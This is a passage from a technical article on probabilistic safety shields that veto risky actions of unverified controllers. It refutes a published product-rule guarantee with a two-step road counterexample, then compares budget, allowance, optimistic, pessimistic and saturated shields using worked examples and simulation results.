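| Dry road | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | Accept |
| Icy road | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | Veto |

At the start, the action has a risk of 0.19, which leaves $R = 0.81$. The action crashes the car immediately with probability 0.10, so $S$ is 0.90 if the car survives. On the dry road, the next action has a risk of 0.10, and $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ is again enough. On the icy road, the supervisor vetoes every action, but the fallback also crashes with probability 0.20, so the veto makes no difference. The car therefore crashes with probability 0.235, the same as without a supervisor.

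Out of 1,000 runs, 100 crash on the first step, another 90 on the ice and another 45 on the dry road, for a total of 235. The theorem would allow at most 200 crashes.

The example satisfies the horizon condition because the highest minimal risk of any safe state is 0.20, on the ice, which equals the threshold. A longer horizon would change nothing because each run ends after two steps.

The error occurs on the dry road. At the start, the action's risk of 0.19 included 0.09 for the cars that would reach the ice and crash there. Once a car is on the dry road, the product no longer includes this 0.09, because $R$ covers only this car's future and $S$ covers only the immediate crashes along its path. But the threshold applies to all runs together, including those that crash on the ice. After the first action, only $0.20 - 0.19 = 0.01$ of the acceptable risk is left. Since 45 percent of runs reach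 the dry road, an action there could have a risk of at most $0.01/0.45$, or about 0.022, but the supervisor accepts one with a risk of 0.10.

### The gap in the proof

In their proof, Zhong and colleagues first write the survival probability as a nested sum over the safe states the system could occupy at each step. They then replace the survival probabilities at each step with the smallest one among the safe states. This can only lower the total, and it leaves a product of the same form as $S \times R$, taken at the worst state for each step. They note that these worst states form a path the supervised system could follow. They argue that the product is therefore at least $1-\rho$, because the supervisor ensures this inequality on every path.

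The supervisor checks the inequality only for the unverified controller's action, and applies that action only if the inequality holds. After a veto, it applies the fallback's action without checking the inequality. On the icy road, the product for the fallback's action is 0.72, and no other action has a higher product. The proof therefore relies on an inequality that is false on one of the two surviving paths.

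The worst states also need not form a possible path, because the proof picks them separately for each step. Suppose a car goes left or right at random where a road forks. On the left, it crashes with probability 0.15 on the next step and is safe on the one after. On the right, the order is reversed. Either way, the car survives both steps with probability 0.85. But the worst state for the earlier step is on the left and the worst state for the later step is on the right, so the proof's product is $0.85 \times 0.85 = 0.7225$. No car can pass through both states, so an inequality that holds on every possible path does not apply to this product.

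The theorem can also be proved without using worst states. Each surviving run gets a weight of $1/S$. When the runs on a given path take a step with survival probability $s$, a share $1-s$ of them crash on average, and the weight of each remaining run grows by a factor of $1/s$. These effects cancel, so the expected total weight stays at its starting value of 1. If $S$ is at least $1-\rho$ on every path that survives to the end, no surviving run weighs more than $1/(1-\rho)$. At least a share $1-\rho$ of all runs must therefore survive, as the theorem requires.

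On the two-step road, a share $0.45 \times 0.9 = 0.405$ of runs survive via the dry road, with a final $S$ of 0.81, and a share $0.45 \times 0.8 = 0.36$ survive via the ice, with a final $S$ of 0.72. Weighting each surviving run by $1/S$ gives a total of $0.405/0.81 + 0.36/0.72 = 1$, as it should. But each run that survives the ice has a weight above $1/0.80$, so fewer survivors are needed to reach that total, and only 76.5 percent of runs survive instead of 80. The theorem fails because the fallback's own risk can push $S$ below $1-\rho$, and the supervisor can't prevent this once the system is in a bad state.

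The proof also treats the supervised policy as depending only on the state and the time, although the supervisor's decisions depend on $S$ and hence on the history. This mismatch does not affect the road example, because there the state and the step number determine the whole path.

Later versions of the work do not correct the error. In the extension to continuous systems, Zhong and colleagues generalise the rule and again argue that the supervisor ensures the inequality for all history paths. Zhong's 2023 dissertation repeats this proof and uses the same step for systems in which an adversary also acts, such as a drone following a vehicle that may accelerate at will. When the model is exact and the requirement is to avoid an unsafe set, the generalised rule reduces to the one from 2019, so the road example is also a counterexample to the later theorem.

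### Vetoes that safety does not require

The rule can also be too strict. In the coin-flip example from the previous section, a strongly permissive supervisor would leave alone a controller that chooses the fatal action only after heads. Under the product rule, $S$ is 1 after the coin flip, because the flip is harmless, but $R$ is 0 for the fatal action, so the supervisor vetoes it. The product rule therefore has neither of the two properties that Heck and colleagues proved incompatible.

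The supervisor never accepts an action whose risk from the current state exceeds $\rho$, however unlikely that state was. Suppose a run reaches a state with probability 0.01, and the controller proposes an action there with a risk of 0.3. The action adds only 0.003 to the risk of the whole run, but a supervisor with a threshold of 0.2 vetoes it because $R$ is 0.7. The rule can thus be too strict about a single unlikely branch and still accept too much total risk across many branches.

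In a long run, $S$ can fall below $1-\rho$. Since $R$ is at most 1, no action can pass after that, and the unverified controller has no further influence on the run. The supervisor rejects even proposals identical to the fallback's action. These vetoes lower the acceptance rate without changing what the system does.

### A weaker guarantee that holds

Under the horizon condition, the rule guarantees that the probability of failure is at most $2\rho - \rho^2$, slightly less than twice the threshold. The proof works backwards from the end of the run.

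Write $c = 1-\rho$. The claim is that whenever the system is still safe and $S \ge c$, it survives the remaining steps with probability at least

$$\frac{c^2}{S}.$$

Survival is certain at the end of the horizon. Since $S \ge c$, the fraction is at most $c$ and therefore at most 1, so the claim holds there. We then assume that the claim holds one step later and consider what the supervisor can do at the current step.

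Suppose it accepts an action with one-step survival probability $s$. Surviving the rest of the run includes surviving the next step, so $R \le s$. The supervisor accepted the action because $S \times R \ge c$, so the new product $S \times s$ is also at least $c$. The system survives the step with probability $s$, and from then on it survives with probability at least $c^2/(S s)$. Multiplying the two gives

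$$s \times \frac{c^2}{S s} = \frac{c^2}{S}.$$

If the supervisor instead vetoes the action and the product is still at least $c$ after the fallback's action, the same calculation applies, with $s$ now being that action's survival probability.

In the remaining case, the fallback's action takes the product below $c$. No later proposal can pass, so the fallback acts from the current step to the end of the run. By the horizon condition, it keeps the system safe with probability at least $c$, and $c \ge c^2/S$ because $S \ge c$.

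The claim therefore holds at every step. At the start $S = 1$, so the whole run is safe with probability at least $c^2 = (1-\rho)^2$, and the probability of failure is at most

$$1 - (1-\rho)^2 = 2\rho - \rho^2.$$

For the two-step road this limit is 0.36, well above the actual 0.235. In other systems the failure probability can come arbitrarily close to the limit. For example, with a threshold of 0.10, the supervisor accepts a first action that crashes with probability 0.099, and $S$ becomes 0.901. The controller then repeats an action that never causes a crash directly but leads with probability 0.01 to a hazardous state, where even the fallback crashes with probability 0.10 before the system is safe for good. Each time, $R$ is $1 - 0.01 \times 0.10 = 0.999$ and its product with $S$ is just above 0.90, so the supervisor accepts. After 500 such steps, more than 99 percent of the cars that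 survived the first action have entered the hazardous state. The total probability of a crash is about 0.1885, just below the limit of 0.19.

Given this result, running the rule with a lower threshold of $1 - \sqrt{1-\rho}$ keeps the actual risk at or below $\rho$, which is the guarantee the theorem was meant to give. For a target of 1 percent, this threshold is about 0.501 percent. The lower threshold leads to more vetoes and a shorter horizon, since the minimal risk in every safe state must now be within it.

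The same proof gives a more precise result if the minimal risk is at most $v$ in every safe state. The fallback then survives with probability at least $1-v$ instead of $1-\rho$, and the limit becomes $\rho + v - \rho v$. If the fallback is perfectly safe from every safe state, $v$ is zero and the original theorem holds.

### Without the horizon condition

If some safe states have a minimal risk above $\rho$, the rule gives almost no protection. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.1 and one of the controller's actions makes a vehicle's brakes fail with probability 0.1 each time the controller takes it. A vehicle without brakes always crashes one step later. The fallback's action never damages the brakes, so the minimal risk at the start is zero.

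The supervisor accepts the first such action, because $S$ is 1 and $R$ is 0.9. If the brakes fail, it vetoes everything that follows, but the crash is already certain. If they hold, $S$ is still 1, because the action could not cause an immediate crash. The supervisor therefore accepts the same action again, with the same product of 0.9. After ten accepted actions, the probability that the brakes have failed at some point is

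$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

This is more than six times the threshold, and with more steps it approaches 1. In this example $S$ never records any of the risk the controller has taken, because every crash comes one step after the action that caused it. On the two-step road $S$ also fails to record the risk from the ice, but there the horizon condition limits how dangerous the ice can be.

Such systems are not unusual. For example, a car that has not crashed yet may be so close to an obstacle that no action can prevent a crash. An engineer applying the rule has to include these states in the unsafe set, so that entering one lowers $S$ immediately. In the brake example, $S$ would then fall to 0.9 after the first action, and the supervisor would veto the second.

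### The two simulated case studies

Zhong and colleagues tested the rule on the heated room and the traffic light from the first section, with a million simulated runs of each. They deliberately used bad unverified controllers. The room's controller always left the heater off, although the temperature outside was −1 °C and the room started at 19.01 °C, just above the lower limit of 19 °C. The traffic light controlled one of two entries to a road where the density of cars had to stay below 20, and its controller switched it between green and red at every step.

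| | Heated room | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| Required share of safe runs | 99% | 99.95% |
| Safe runs with the supervisor | 99.02% | 99.958% |
| Safe runs with the fallback alone | 99.18% | 99.989% |
| Safe runs with the unverified controller alone | 0% | 0% |
| Acceptance rate | 19.12% | 8.51% |
| Average time per check | 33 microseconds | 32 microseconds |

Both supervised systems met their targets. The checks took a negligible part of each step's time. The traffic model had ten times as many states as the room model, yet its checks were no slower, so fixed overheads probably accounted for most of the checking time.

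In the room, the supervisor accepted 19 percent of proposals, or between seven and eight of the 40 in an average run. Some of these did not reduce safety, because turning the heater off is the safest action when the room is close to its upper limit of 21 °C.

The traffic light's acceptance rate of only 8.5 percent suggests that $S$ had fallen too far in many runs. The controller proposed a red light at half of all steps, so the supervisor must have rejected most of those proposals. It did so even though the fallback would presumably have chosen red too, since red lets in fewer cars.

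These results are consistent with the theorem being false. The theorem is stated for every controller and every finite model, so one counterexample refutes it, however many simulations succeed. Each case study tested one controller from one starting state, and neither controller was designed to exploit the rule by proposing exactly as much risk as the product allowed on each branch.

The heated room also tests the weak point only mildly. In the paper's model, full heating raises the expected temperature from 19.01 to about 19.5 °C in the first step, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. The probability of falling below 19 °C in this step is therefore about 0.6 percent, whatever the fallback does. The fallback alone failed in 0.82 percent of runs, so about three quarters of its risk came from the first step. Every run takes this step from the same state, and $S$ accounts for its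 risk correctly on all the branches that follow. The rule goes wrong when later risks differ greatly between branches, but in this test little of the risk came after the first step.

After the first step, $S$ is at most 0.9938, so the supervisor can then accept only actions with a risk of less than about 0.4 percent. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 percent to make the guarantee valid would be impractical here, because $S$ would be below the required 0.995 after a single step and the supervisor would veto every proposal for the rest of the run. The horizon condition would also fail, because at 19 °C even full heating leaves a 0.7 percent chance that the temperature drops below the limit on the next step.

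The margin is also small. The supervised room failed in 0.98 percent of runs, against a limit of 1 percent. With a million runs, the standard error is about 0.01 percentage points, so the result is only two standard errors below the limit. The weaker guarantee would allow failure in up to 1.99 percent of runs.

The traffic result is harder to assess, because the parameters printed in the paper do not reproduce it. When the density is just under 20 and the light is red, the printed model gives an expected density of 18 at the next step. The noise has a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the density has about an 8 percent chance of exceeding the limit at that step. The horizon condition allows at most a 0.05 percent chance over all 8,186 steps. At least one printed value must therefore differ from the one used in the simulation.

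Finally, the theorem applies to the grid model, while the room and the road have continuous states. In their later paper, Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the 2019 guarantee did not account for the effect of the grid and that only experiments could validate it.

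## Charging accepted actions to a risk budget

The product rule fails on the two-step road because it stops counting the risk of the ice once the car is on the dry road. A supervisor can avoid this mistake by starting with a fixed budget of risk, deducting the risk that each accepted action adds, and never adding any back.

### The budget rule

The starting budget is the part of the threshold that the safest policy does not already use up:

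$$B_0 = \rho - V_H(x_0).$$

At step $t$ the supervisor charges a proposed action $a$ its risk increase,

$$c_t(a) = Q_{H-t}(x_t,a) - V_{H-t}(x_t).$$

If $c_t(a) \le B_t$, the supervisor accepts the action and lowers the budget to $B_{t+1} = B_t - c_t(a)$. Otherwise, it vetoes the action and the fallback acts instead. The fallback has no charge, so the budget stays the same.

On the two-step road the threshold is 0.20 and the minimal risk at the start is 0, so the whole 0.20 is available.

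| Situation | Budget before | Charge for the unverified action | Decision | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.19 | Accept | 0.01 |
| Dry road | 0.01 | 0.10 | Veto | 0.01 |
| Icy road | 0.01 | 0 | Accept | 0.01 |

The car now crashes with probability $0.10 + 0.45 \times 0.20 = 0.19$. On the ice the supervisor accepts the action, because the fallback would do no better there.

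In the three-state example, the threshold is 0.2 and the minimal risk is 0.10, which leaves a budget of 0.10. Each risky action uses 0.09 of it, so the supervisor accepts one and vetoes a second. The rule "at most one risky action per run" gives the same result here, but the budget also works when some actions are more dangerous than others. Unlike the additive δ-shield, it lets the controller use the budget at any step.

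The rule needs no more computation than the product rule, since the supervisor stores one number and looks up minimal risks in the same table. The rule also doesn't need the horizon condition, because only the starting state's minimal risk has to be within the threshold.

Even after the budget is exhausted, the supervisor still accepts actions that add no risk, including any proposal identical to the fallback's. This would matter in the two case studies from 2019. In the heated room, the fallback's risk would leave a budget of only about 0.18 percentage points, but turning the heater off near the upper limit would use none of it. At the traffic light, a supervisor with a budget would accept a red light whenever the fallback would also choose red, however long the run had lasted.

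### Proof of the guarantee

The proof follows the minimal risk through a run. Let $M_t = V_{H-t}(x_t)$ be the minimal risk at step $t$, and let it stay at 1 once the system has entered the unsafe set. While the system is safe, an action $a_t$ leads to an average minimal risk of $Q_{H-t}(x_t,a_t)$ at the next step. By the definition of the charge,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[M_{t+1} \mid \text{path so far}, a_t\big] = M_t + c_t(a_t).$$

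So on average the minimal risk rises at each step by exactly the charge. Adding up these rises from the first step to the last makes all the intermediate terms cancel, which mathematicians call telescoping:

$$\mathbb{E}[M_H] = M_0 + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c_t(a_t)\Big].$$

Charges after a failure count as zero. At the end of the run $M_H$ is 1 if the system has failed and 0 if it has not, so its average is the probability of failure. This gives

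$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = V_H(x_0) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c_t(a_t)\Big].$$

The supervisor keeps the total charge on every path at or below $B_0$, so the average total over paths is also at most $B_0$. The probability of failure is therefore at most $V_H(x_0) + B_0 = \rho$.

The proof's only assumption about the controller is that it cannot foresee chance events. Given the state and the action, the model determines the probabilities of the next state, regardless of why the controller chose that action. The guarantee therefore holds for every controller, so the budget rule has strong safety. The guarantee requires an exact model and an exactly measured state.

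### The same identity in reinforcement learning

The equation for the probability of failure is a case of the *performance difference lemma*. Kakade and Langford (2002) studied how to update a policy without making it worse in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. They used the *advantage* of an action, which is the value of taking it now and following the current policy afterwards, minus the value of following the current policy throughout. By the lemma, the value of policy A minus the value of policy B is the expected sum of the advantages of A's actions, measured against B. If "value" means the probability of failure and B is the fallback, the advantage of an action is its risk increase.

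*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) credits the lemma to Kakade and Langford and uses it to build a supervisor for a training method called SAILR. The supervisor replaces an action with the backup policy's action if the original action's advantage in risk exceeds a fixed number $\eta$. Wagener, Boots and Cheng prefer this to a limit on the risk itself because a run can reach states where the backup is useless for safety. With a limit on risk, the supervisor would veto every action in those states, but the advantage there is near zero, so the controller can continue.

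SAILR applies a threshold $\eta$ at each step and keeps no running budget. Its guarantee uses a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, which gives less weight to failures further in the future. If the risk estimates never understate the danger, the supervised policy's discounted risk exceeds the estimate for the backup by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.001$, this bound is 0.1. Setting $\eta = 0$ removes the excess, but then the controller may only take actions that are estimated to be at least as safe as the backup's.

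Wagener and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged running robot, the "half-cheetah", to move fast while keeping one of its links within a set range of heights. SAILR caused orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the standard methods they compared it with. They also wanted the trained controller to be safe without the supervisor. A version of SAILR that intervened according to a simple prediction of the link's height had no violations in training, but its controller was consistently unsafe on its own.

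The lemma holds for any fallback, not only the safest one. This helps in large systems, where engineers may be able to estimate the risk of one given controller but not the minimum over all controllers. The budget then starts at $\rho$ minus the fallback's own risk, and each charge measures the action's risk relative to that of the fallback's action. A charge is negative when the controller proposes something safer than the fallback would have done. The supervisor can add the size of a negative charge to the budget without weakening the guarantee, since the sum of charges on every path still stays within the starting budget.

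### Why good luck earns no refund

The supervisor can soundly credit the budget for a safer choice, but not for a lucky outcome. Suppose the first action on the two-step road is charged 0.19 and the car then reaches the dry road. Returning the 0.19 would be unsound, even though nothing bad has happened and the minimal risk from there is 0.

But the cars that crash on the first step or on the ice have already used that risk. If the supervisor returned the 0.19 to the budget, it would accept the second action as well, and the probability of a crash would rise to 0.235, as it does under the product rule.

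Restoring the budget after a risky action turns out safely does more harm when the controller can repeat the action. In the delayed-crash example, where each risky action makes the brakes fail with probability 0.1, the first such action uses up the whole budget. If the supervisor restored the budget whenever the brakes held, it would accept the action every time, as the product rule does.

For the same reason, the supervisor does not charge the budget for bad luck. A car on the ice and a car on the dry road both have 0.01 of their budget left, although the minimal risk of the car on the ice has jumped to 0.20, because the charge of 0.19 already covered the possibility of ice.

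### Dividing the allowance among the next states

The budget rule is often stricter than safety requires. The guarantee only needs the total charge to stay within the budget on average across runs, but the supervisor keeps it within the budget on every run. In the coin-flip example, the fatal action carries a charge of 1 after either heads or tails. This exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so the supervisor vetoes the action in both cases. The system never fails, although the threshold allows half of all runs to fail.

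A more general rule removes this waste. Let the *allowance* $q$ be the largest probability of failure that the supervisor may still permit from the current state. Under the budget rule, it is the minimal risk plus the remaining budget. At the start of a run it equals $\rho$. When the supervisor accepts an action $a$ in state $x$ with $n$ steps left, it assigns a new allowance $q'(y)$ to each possible next state $y$. The assignment has to meet two conditions:

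$$q'(y) \ge V_{n-1}(y) \text{ for every possible } y, \qquad \sum_y P(y \mid x,a)\, q'(y) \le q.$$

The first condition is necessary because no policy can reduce the risk from $y$ below its minimum. The second keeps the average within the current allowance. Both can be met exactly when $Q_n(x,a) \le q$, so the supervisor accepts an action when it satisfies this inequality, which the fallback's action always does.

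Backward induction shows that this rule is safe. At the end of the run, an unsafe state has an allowance of at least 1 and every other state has at least 0, so no state's risk exceeds its allowance. At any earlier step, the risk is the average of the risks one step later. If none of those later risks exceeds its allowance, their average is at most the average of the allowances, which is at most $q$.

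The budget rule is the special case in which every next state receives its minimal risk plus the same remaining budget. On the road, this gives an allowance of 1.01 to a crashed car, 0.21 to a car on the ice and 0.01 to a car on the dry road. The extra 0.01 is useless to a crashed car, whose risk cannot exceed 1, and to a car on the ice, where every action is equally dangerous. If the supervisor gives those two states only their minimal risk, the dry road can have the remaining $0.01/0.45$, or about 0.022. This is still too little for an action with a risk of 0.10. But a supervisor that may randomise can accept the action 22 percent of the time, and the probability of a crash is then exactly 0.20.

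In the coin-flip example, the supervisor can assign an allowance of 1 to heads and 0 to tails. It then accepts the fatal action after heads and vetoes it after tails, so a controller that always chooses the fatal action fails with probability 0.5. Unequal allowances also help with rare states, because even a large allowance for an unlikely state uses up little of the current state's allowance.

The supervisor has to assign the allowances before the next state is drawn. If it could wait until after the coin flip, it would give the allowance of 1 to whichever side came up, and the controller that is fatal on both sides would always fail.

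The remaining problem is choosing a good assignment. An allowance of 1 for heads is wasted on a controller that is fatal only after tails, and a supervisor that receives only the current proposal cannot determine which controller it is supervising.

### Letting the controller choose the allowances

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the controller choose the allowance for each possible next state. Their controller must keep the probability of ever reaching the unsafe set below a limit, both during and after training. Each state of their enlarged system is a pair $(x,q)$ of an original state and an allowance, which they call a "safety level". A run starts at $(x_0,\rho)$. At each step the controller submits an action and an allowance $q'(y)$ for every possible next state $y$. If the system moves to $y$, the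 new enlarged state is $(y, q'(y))$.

The shield admits only two kinds of submission: those that satisfy the two conditions above, and random mixtures of actions whose average allowance stays within $q$. The controller needs no other memory for safety, because $q$ contains everything about the past that matters for it. Even to perform well, a controller may need some memory, because the best safe policy may have to depend on more than the current state when rewards lose value over time but failures do not.

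Because their guarantee has no fixed horizon, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues cannot compute the minimal risk exactly by a fixed number of backward rounds. Stopping the rounds early gives a figure that may be too low, and a state could then receive an allowance that no policy can meet. They therefore compute an upper bound $\beta$ that exceeds the true minimal risk by at most a chosen $\varepsilon$. The bound must also satisfy

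$$\min_a \sum_y P(y \mid x,a)\,\beta(y) \le \beta(x)$$

in every safe state. This ensures that at least one valid submission always exists, since an allowance of at least $\beta(x)$ is enough to give each next state its own $\beta(y)$.

By the safety theorem, every memoryless policy in the enlarged system reaches the unsafe set with probability at most $\rho$. The proof uses induction to bound the probability of failure within $n$ steps from $(x,q)$ by $q$, then lets $n$ go to infinity. The learner can therefore explore freely within the shield, and an untrained controller has the same guarantee as a trained one.

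Under a second theorem, the best policy in the enlarged system earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original one if $\beta$ is exact. If $\beta$ is only an upper bound, the reward approaches this optimum as $\beta$ approaches the true minimal risk. This convergence requires some policy with a risk strictly below the threshold, because otherwise even a slight overestimate could rule out every policy. The theorem does not quantify how small $\varepsilon$ has to be for a given loss of reward.

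In the proof of the exact case, a safe policy can submit its true risk from each next state as the allowance. These numbers always satisfy the two conditions, so the shield never has to interfere with a safe controller that reports its plans accurately. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the supervisor in that theorem receives no information about other branches, while the allowances provide it here. In the coin-flip example, a controller that is fatal only after heads would submit 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

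The supervisor does not have to trust these reports. A controller that is fatal on both sides cannot submit 1 for both, since their average would exceed 0.5. The shield later enforces whatever numbers the controller submits. But the controller must be able to produce these numbers, and an existing neural network that outputs only a steering angle cannot. Its supervisor has to choose the allowances itself, for example by the budget rule.

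Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on six simulated tasks.

| Task | States in the safety model | Limit on the probability of failure | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, version 1 | 81 | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, version 2 | 900 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing, version 1 | 400 | 0.01 | 200,000 |
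| Bridge crossing, version 2 | 400 | 0.01 | 200,000 |
| Pac-Man with one ghost | over 100,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 |

In the streaming task, the controller fills a data buffer at a fast or a slow rate and should rarely use the fast rate in more than half of its 40 steps. In the colour-bomb tasks, it looks for coloured zones on a grid that also contains bombs. In the bridge tasks, it must cross a field of lava, and 4 percent of its moves go in a random direction. The Pac-Man safety model leaves out the coins, which don't affect whether the ghost catches the player.

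The shielded learner stayed within the limit on all six tasks throughout training. It learned every task within 100,000 steps, and in the grid tasks it reached the maximum reward of 1 or came very close. It learned only slightly more slowly than PPO without a shield, except on the bridge tasks. There the unshielded learner quickly settled on the direct route past the lava, while the shielded one had to find a longer, safer route.

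Two established methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, also learned to respect the limits but failed to optimise the reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suspected that the limits were too tight for these methods, so they raised the limit to 0.5 and trained for up to a million steps. CPO then found the best policy on the first colour-bomb task and in media streaming, though much more slowly than the shielded learner. PPO-Lagrangian did not find it on either task. The shield has an advantage in this comparison because it receives a model of the dangers in advance, whereas the other two methods have to discover them by failing.

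*ProSh* (2025) also pairs each state with a risk budget and requires the expected budget after a step to approximately equal the current one, but it does not need a known model. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead ignores the risk that a run has already taken, to keep the computation manageable. As a result, a run can reach states where the shield permits no action.

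### The optimistic shield

Heck and colleagues also charge actions their risk increase, but they multiply each charge by the probability of the path that led to it. For a controller that does not randomise, let $p_k$ be the probability of the observed path up to step $k$, with $p_0 = 1$. They define the *incurred risk* after the latest proposal, $a_t$, as

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} p_k\,\big(Q(x_k,a_k) - V(x_k)\big),$$

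where $Q$ and $V$ have no step count because there is no fixed horizon. For a controller that randomises, $Q$ is an average over the controller's possible actions, and $p_k$ includes the probabilities of the actions it drew. The *optimistic shield* accepts a proposal if the incurred risk is at most $\rho - V(x_0)$, the same starting budget as before.

The weights can be read as measuring how much each decision adds to the risk of the whole run. On an unlikely path, the optimistic shield therefore charges only a small part of the risk increase, while the budget rule would charge all of it.

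The performance difference lemma explains why this shield has strong permissiveness. A controller's excess risk over the minimum is the sum of the weighted risk increases over all possible paths. The incurred risk includes only the terms from the observed path, and none of the other terms is negative, so it cannot exceed the controller's excess risk. If the controller is within the threshold, its incurred risk stays within the budget on every path, and the shield never interferes.

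The shield gives a much weaker safety guarantee, which Heck and colleagues call *weak safety*. At every point of a run, the choices made so far must be consistent with some safe policy. To find such a policy, suppose that the controller would have acted as safely as possible on every branch that did not occur. Heck and colleagues compare this to treating the controller as innocent until proven guilty. The controller's risk is then the minimal risk plus the incurred risk, and this sum is within the threshold.

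The shield is unsafe because each branch can use the whole budget. In the coin-flip example, the fatal action after heads has a weight of 0.5 and a risk increase of 1, so the shield charges 0.5 and accepts it. After tails, the charge is again 0.5, and the history doesn't record what the controller would have done after heads, so the shield accepts the fatal action there too. A controller that takes the fatal action on both branches is certain to fail.

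With more branches, even a very low threshold gives no protection. Suppose chance first selects one of 100 equally likely states, and the controller then proposes a fatal action. The charge on each branch is $0.01 \times 1$, which a threshold of 0.01 permits, so every run fails. Long runs have the same problem. After ten fair coin flips, the observed path has a probability of about 0.001, so the shield charges almost nothing for any later action.

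In Heck and colleagues' simulations of a slippery corridor, a controller that chose its actions at random fell into the pit with probability 0.73 under the optimistic shield, although the threshold was 0.05. The probability was the same without a shield.

### The pessimistic shield

The *pessimistic shield* makes the opposite assumption about the branches it cannot observe. Let $\overline V(x)$ be the maximal risk, the probability of failure from $x$ when every later action is as dangerous as possible, and let $\overline Q(x,a)$ be the risk of taking $a$ first and then acting as dangerously as possible. The *incurred safety* measures how much safer the controller has been than this worst case:

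$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} p_k\,\big(\overline V(x_k) - \overline Q(x_k,a_k)\big).$$

The shield accepts a proposal if the incurred safety is at least $\overline V(x_0) - \rho$, the amount by which the worst case exceeds the threshold. Otherwise it allows only the safest actions, so the controller has to act safely before it can choose freely.

This gives strong safety, again by the lemma. The incurred safety on one path is part of the total amount by which the supervised policy falls short of the worst case. Once this part is large enough, the whole policy is within the threshold, whatever it does on other branches. If no path reaches the required amount, the supervised policy takes only the safest actions, so it is safe.

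The pessimistic shield has what Heck and colleagues call *weak permissiveness*, but not strong permissiveness. It interferes only when the choices so far are consistent with some unsafe policy. In the coin-flip example, it never accepts the fatal action on either side, because the controller might also have chosen the fatal action on the other. On the two-step road, it vetoes the risky action at the start and accepts the one on the dry road, so the car crashes with probability 0.10.

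In the three-state example with a threshold of 0.2, suppose the controller tosses a fair coin in the first state to choose between the careful and the risky action. The incurred risk is 0.045, which is within the budget of 0.1, so the optimistic shield accepts the choice. The maximal risk at the start is 0.271, so the pessimistic shield requires an incurred safety of at least 0.071. The coin toss gives an incurred safety of only 0.0405, so the pessimistic shield intervenes.

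At a threshold of zero, the pessimistic and optimistic shields make the same decisions as a classical shield. Above zero, the pessimistic shield leaves unchanged every policy that the classical shield does, and the optimistic shield leaves unchanged every policy that the pessimistic one does. In Heck and colleagues' tests, the pessimistic shield was hardly more permissive than the classical one.

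### Three rules on the same examples

The product, budget and optimistic rules can give very different results for the same controller. On the two-step road, the optimistic shield charges $0.45 \times 0.10 = 0.045$ for the action on the dry road. Adding the 0.19 from the start gives 0.235, so the shield vetoes the action, as the budget rule does. The weights do no harm here because only one branch has a risky action after the first step.

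In the delayed-crash example, the optimistic shield charges 0.1 for the first risky action and would charge $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ for the second. The first charge uses up the budget, so the shield vetoes the second action. In the coin-flip example, the product and budget rules veto the fatal action whichever way the coin lands, and only the optimistic shield lets the controller fail.

The table gives the probability of failure when the controller always proposes its risky or fatal action. In the delayed-crash example, it does so ten times.

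| Example | Threshold | Product rule | Budget rule | Optimistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step road | 0.20 | 0.235 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Delayed crash | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

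## Building a list of permitted actions from past runs

In the coin-flip example, the budget rule vetoes the fatal action after both heads and tails, although a threshold of 0.5 would allow it after one of them. A supervisor can permit the action after one outcome if it chooses that outcome before the flip. Heck and colleagues do this with a list that pairs each permitted action with the history after which the controller may take it. They build the list from records of past runs, which show what the controller tends to propose after different histories.

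### Saturated shields

A supervisor $S$ leaves a policy $\pi$ alone if $S(\pi) = \pi$. Heck and colleagues call $S$ *saturated* if it has strong safety and no other safe supervisor leaves alone every policy that $S$ does and at least one more. A saturated supervisor may still veto controllers that are within the threshold, but it cannot stop vetoing any of them without losing safety or interfering with a policy that it now leaves alone.

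The coin flip has infinitely many saturated supervisors. Pick a number $p$ between 0 and 1, and let the controller choose the fatal action with probability at most $p$ after heads and at most $1-p$ after tails. The total risk is then at most

$$0.5\,p + 0.5\,(1-p) = 0.5,$$

which is exactly the threshold, so neither limit can rise unless the other falls. The numbers $p$ and $1-p$ are the allowances of the previous section, and each saturated supervisor divides them differently.

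None of these supervisors is best. With $p = 1$, the supervisor accepts a controller that takes the fatal action only after heads and interferes with one that takes it only after tails. With $p = 0$, it does the reverse. With $p = 0.5$, it vetoes the fatal action after both heads and tails if the controller does not randomise, because such a controller takes the action with probability 1. A saturated supervisor can therefore be of little use to a particular controller, and the engineer has to find one that suits it.

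Saturated supervisors lie between the pessimistic and the optimistic shield. If the pessimistic shield leaves a policy alone, so does every saturated supervisor. The optimistic shield permits an action after a given history whenever at least one saturated supervisor does. It is unsafe because it combines permissions that are safe only separately.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated supervisor exists for every system and every threshold. If runs have a limited length, its existence follows from a finite calculation. In general there are infinitely many histories, and the proof uses the axiom of choice, so it gives no method for finding the supervisor.

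### Adding one pair at a time

The construction approaches a saturated supervisor step by step. It starts with a supervisor that permits only the safest actions, which increase risk by zero. It then goes through a log of history-action pairs, each a path and the action the controller proposed at its end. For each pair, it provisionally adds the action to the list, along with the earlier actions on the same path, since the controller could not reach the end of the path without them. It then computes the highest risk that any controller could cause under the enlarged list. If this risk is at most $\rho$, the pair stays on the list. Otherwise, the construction discards it.

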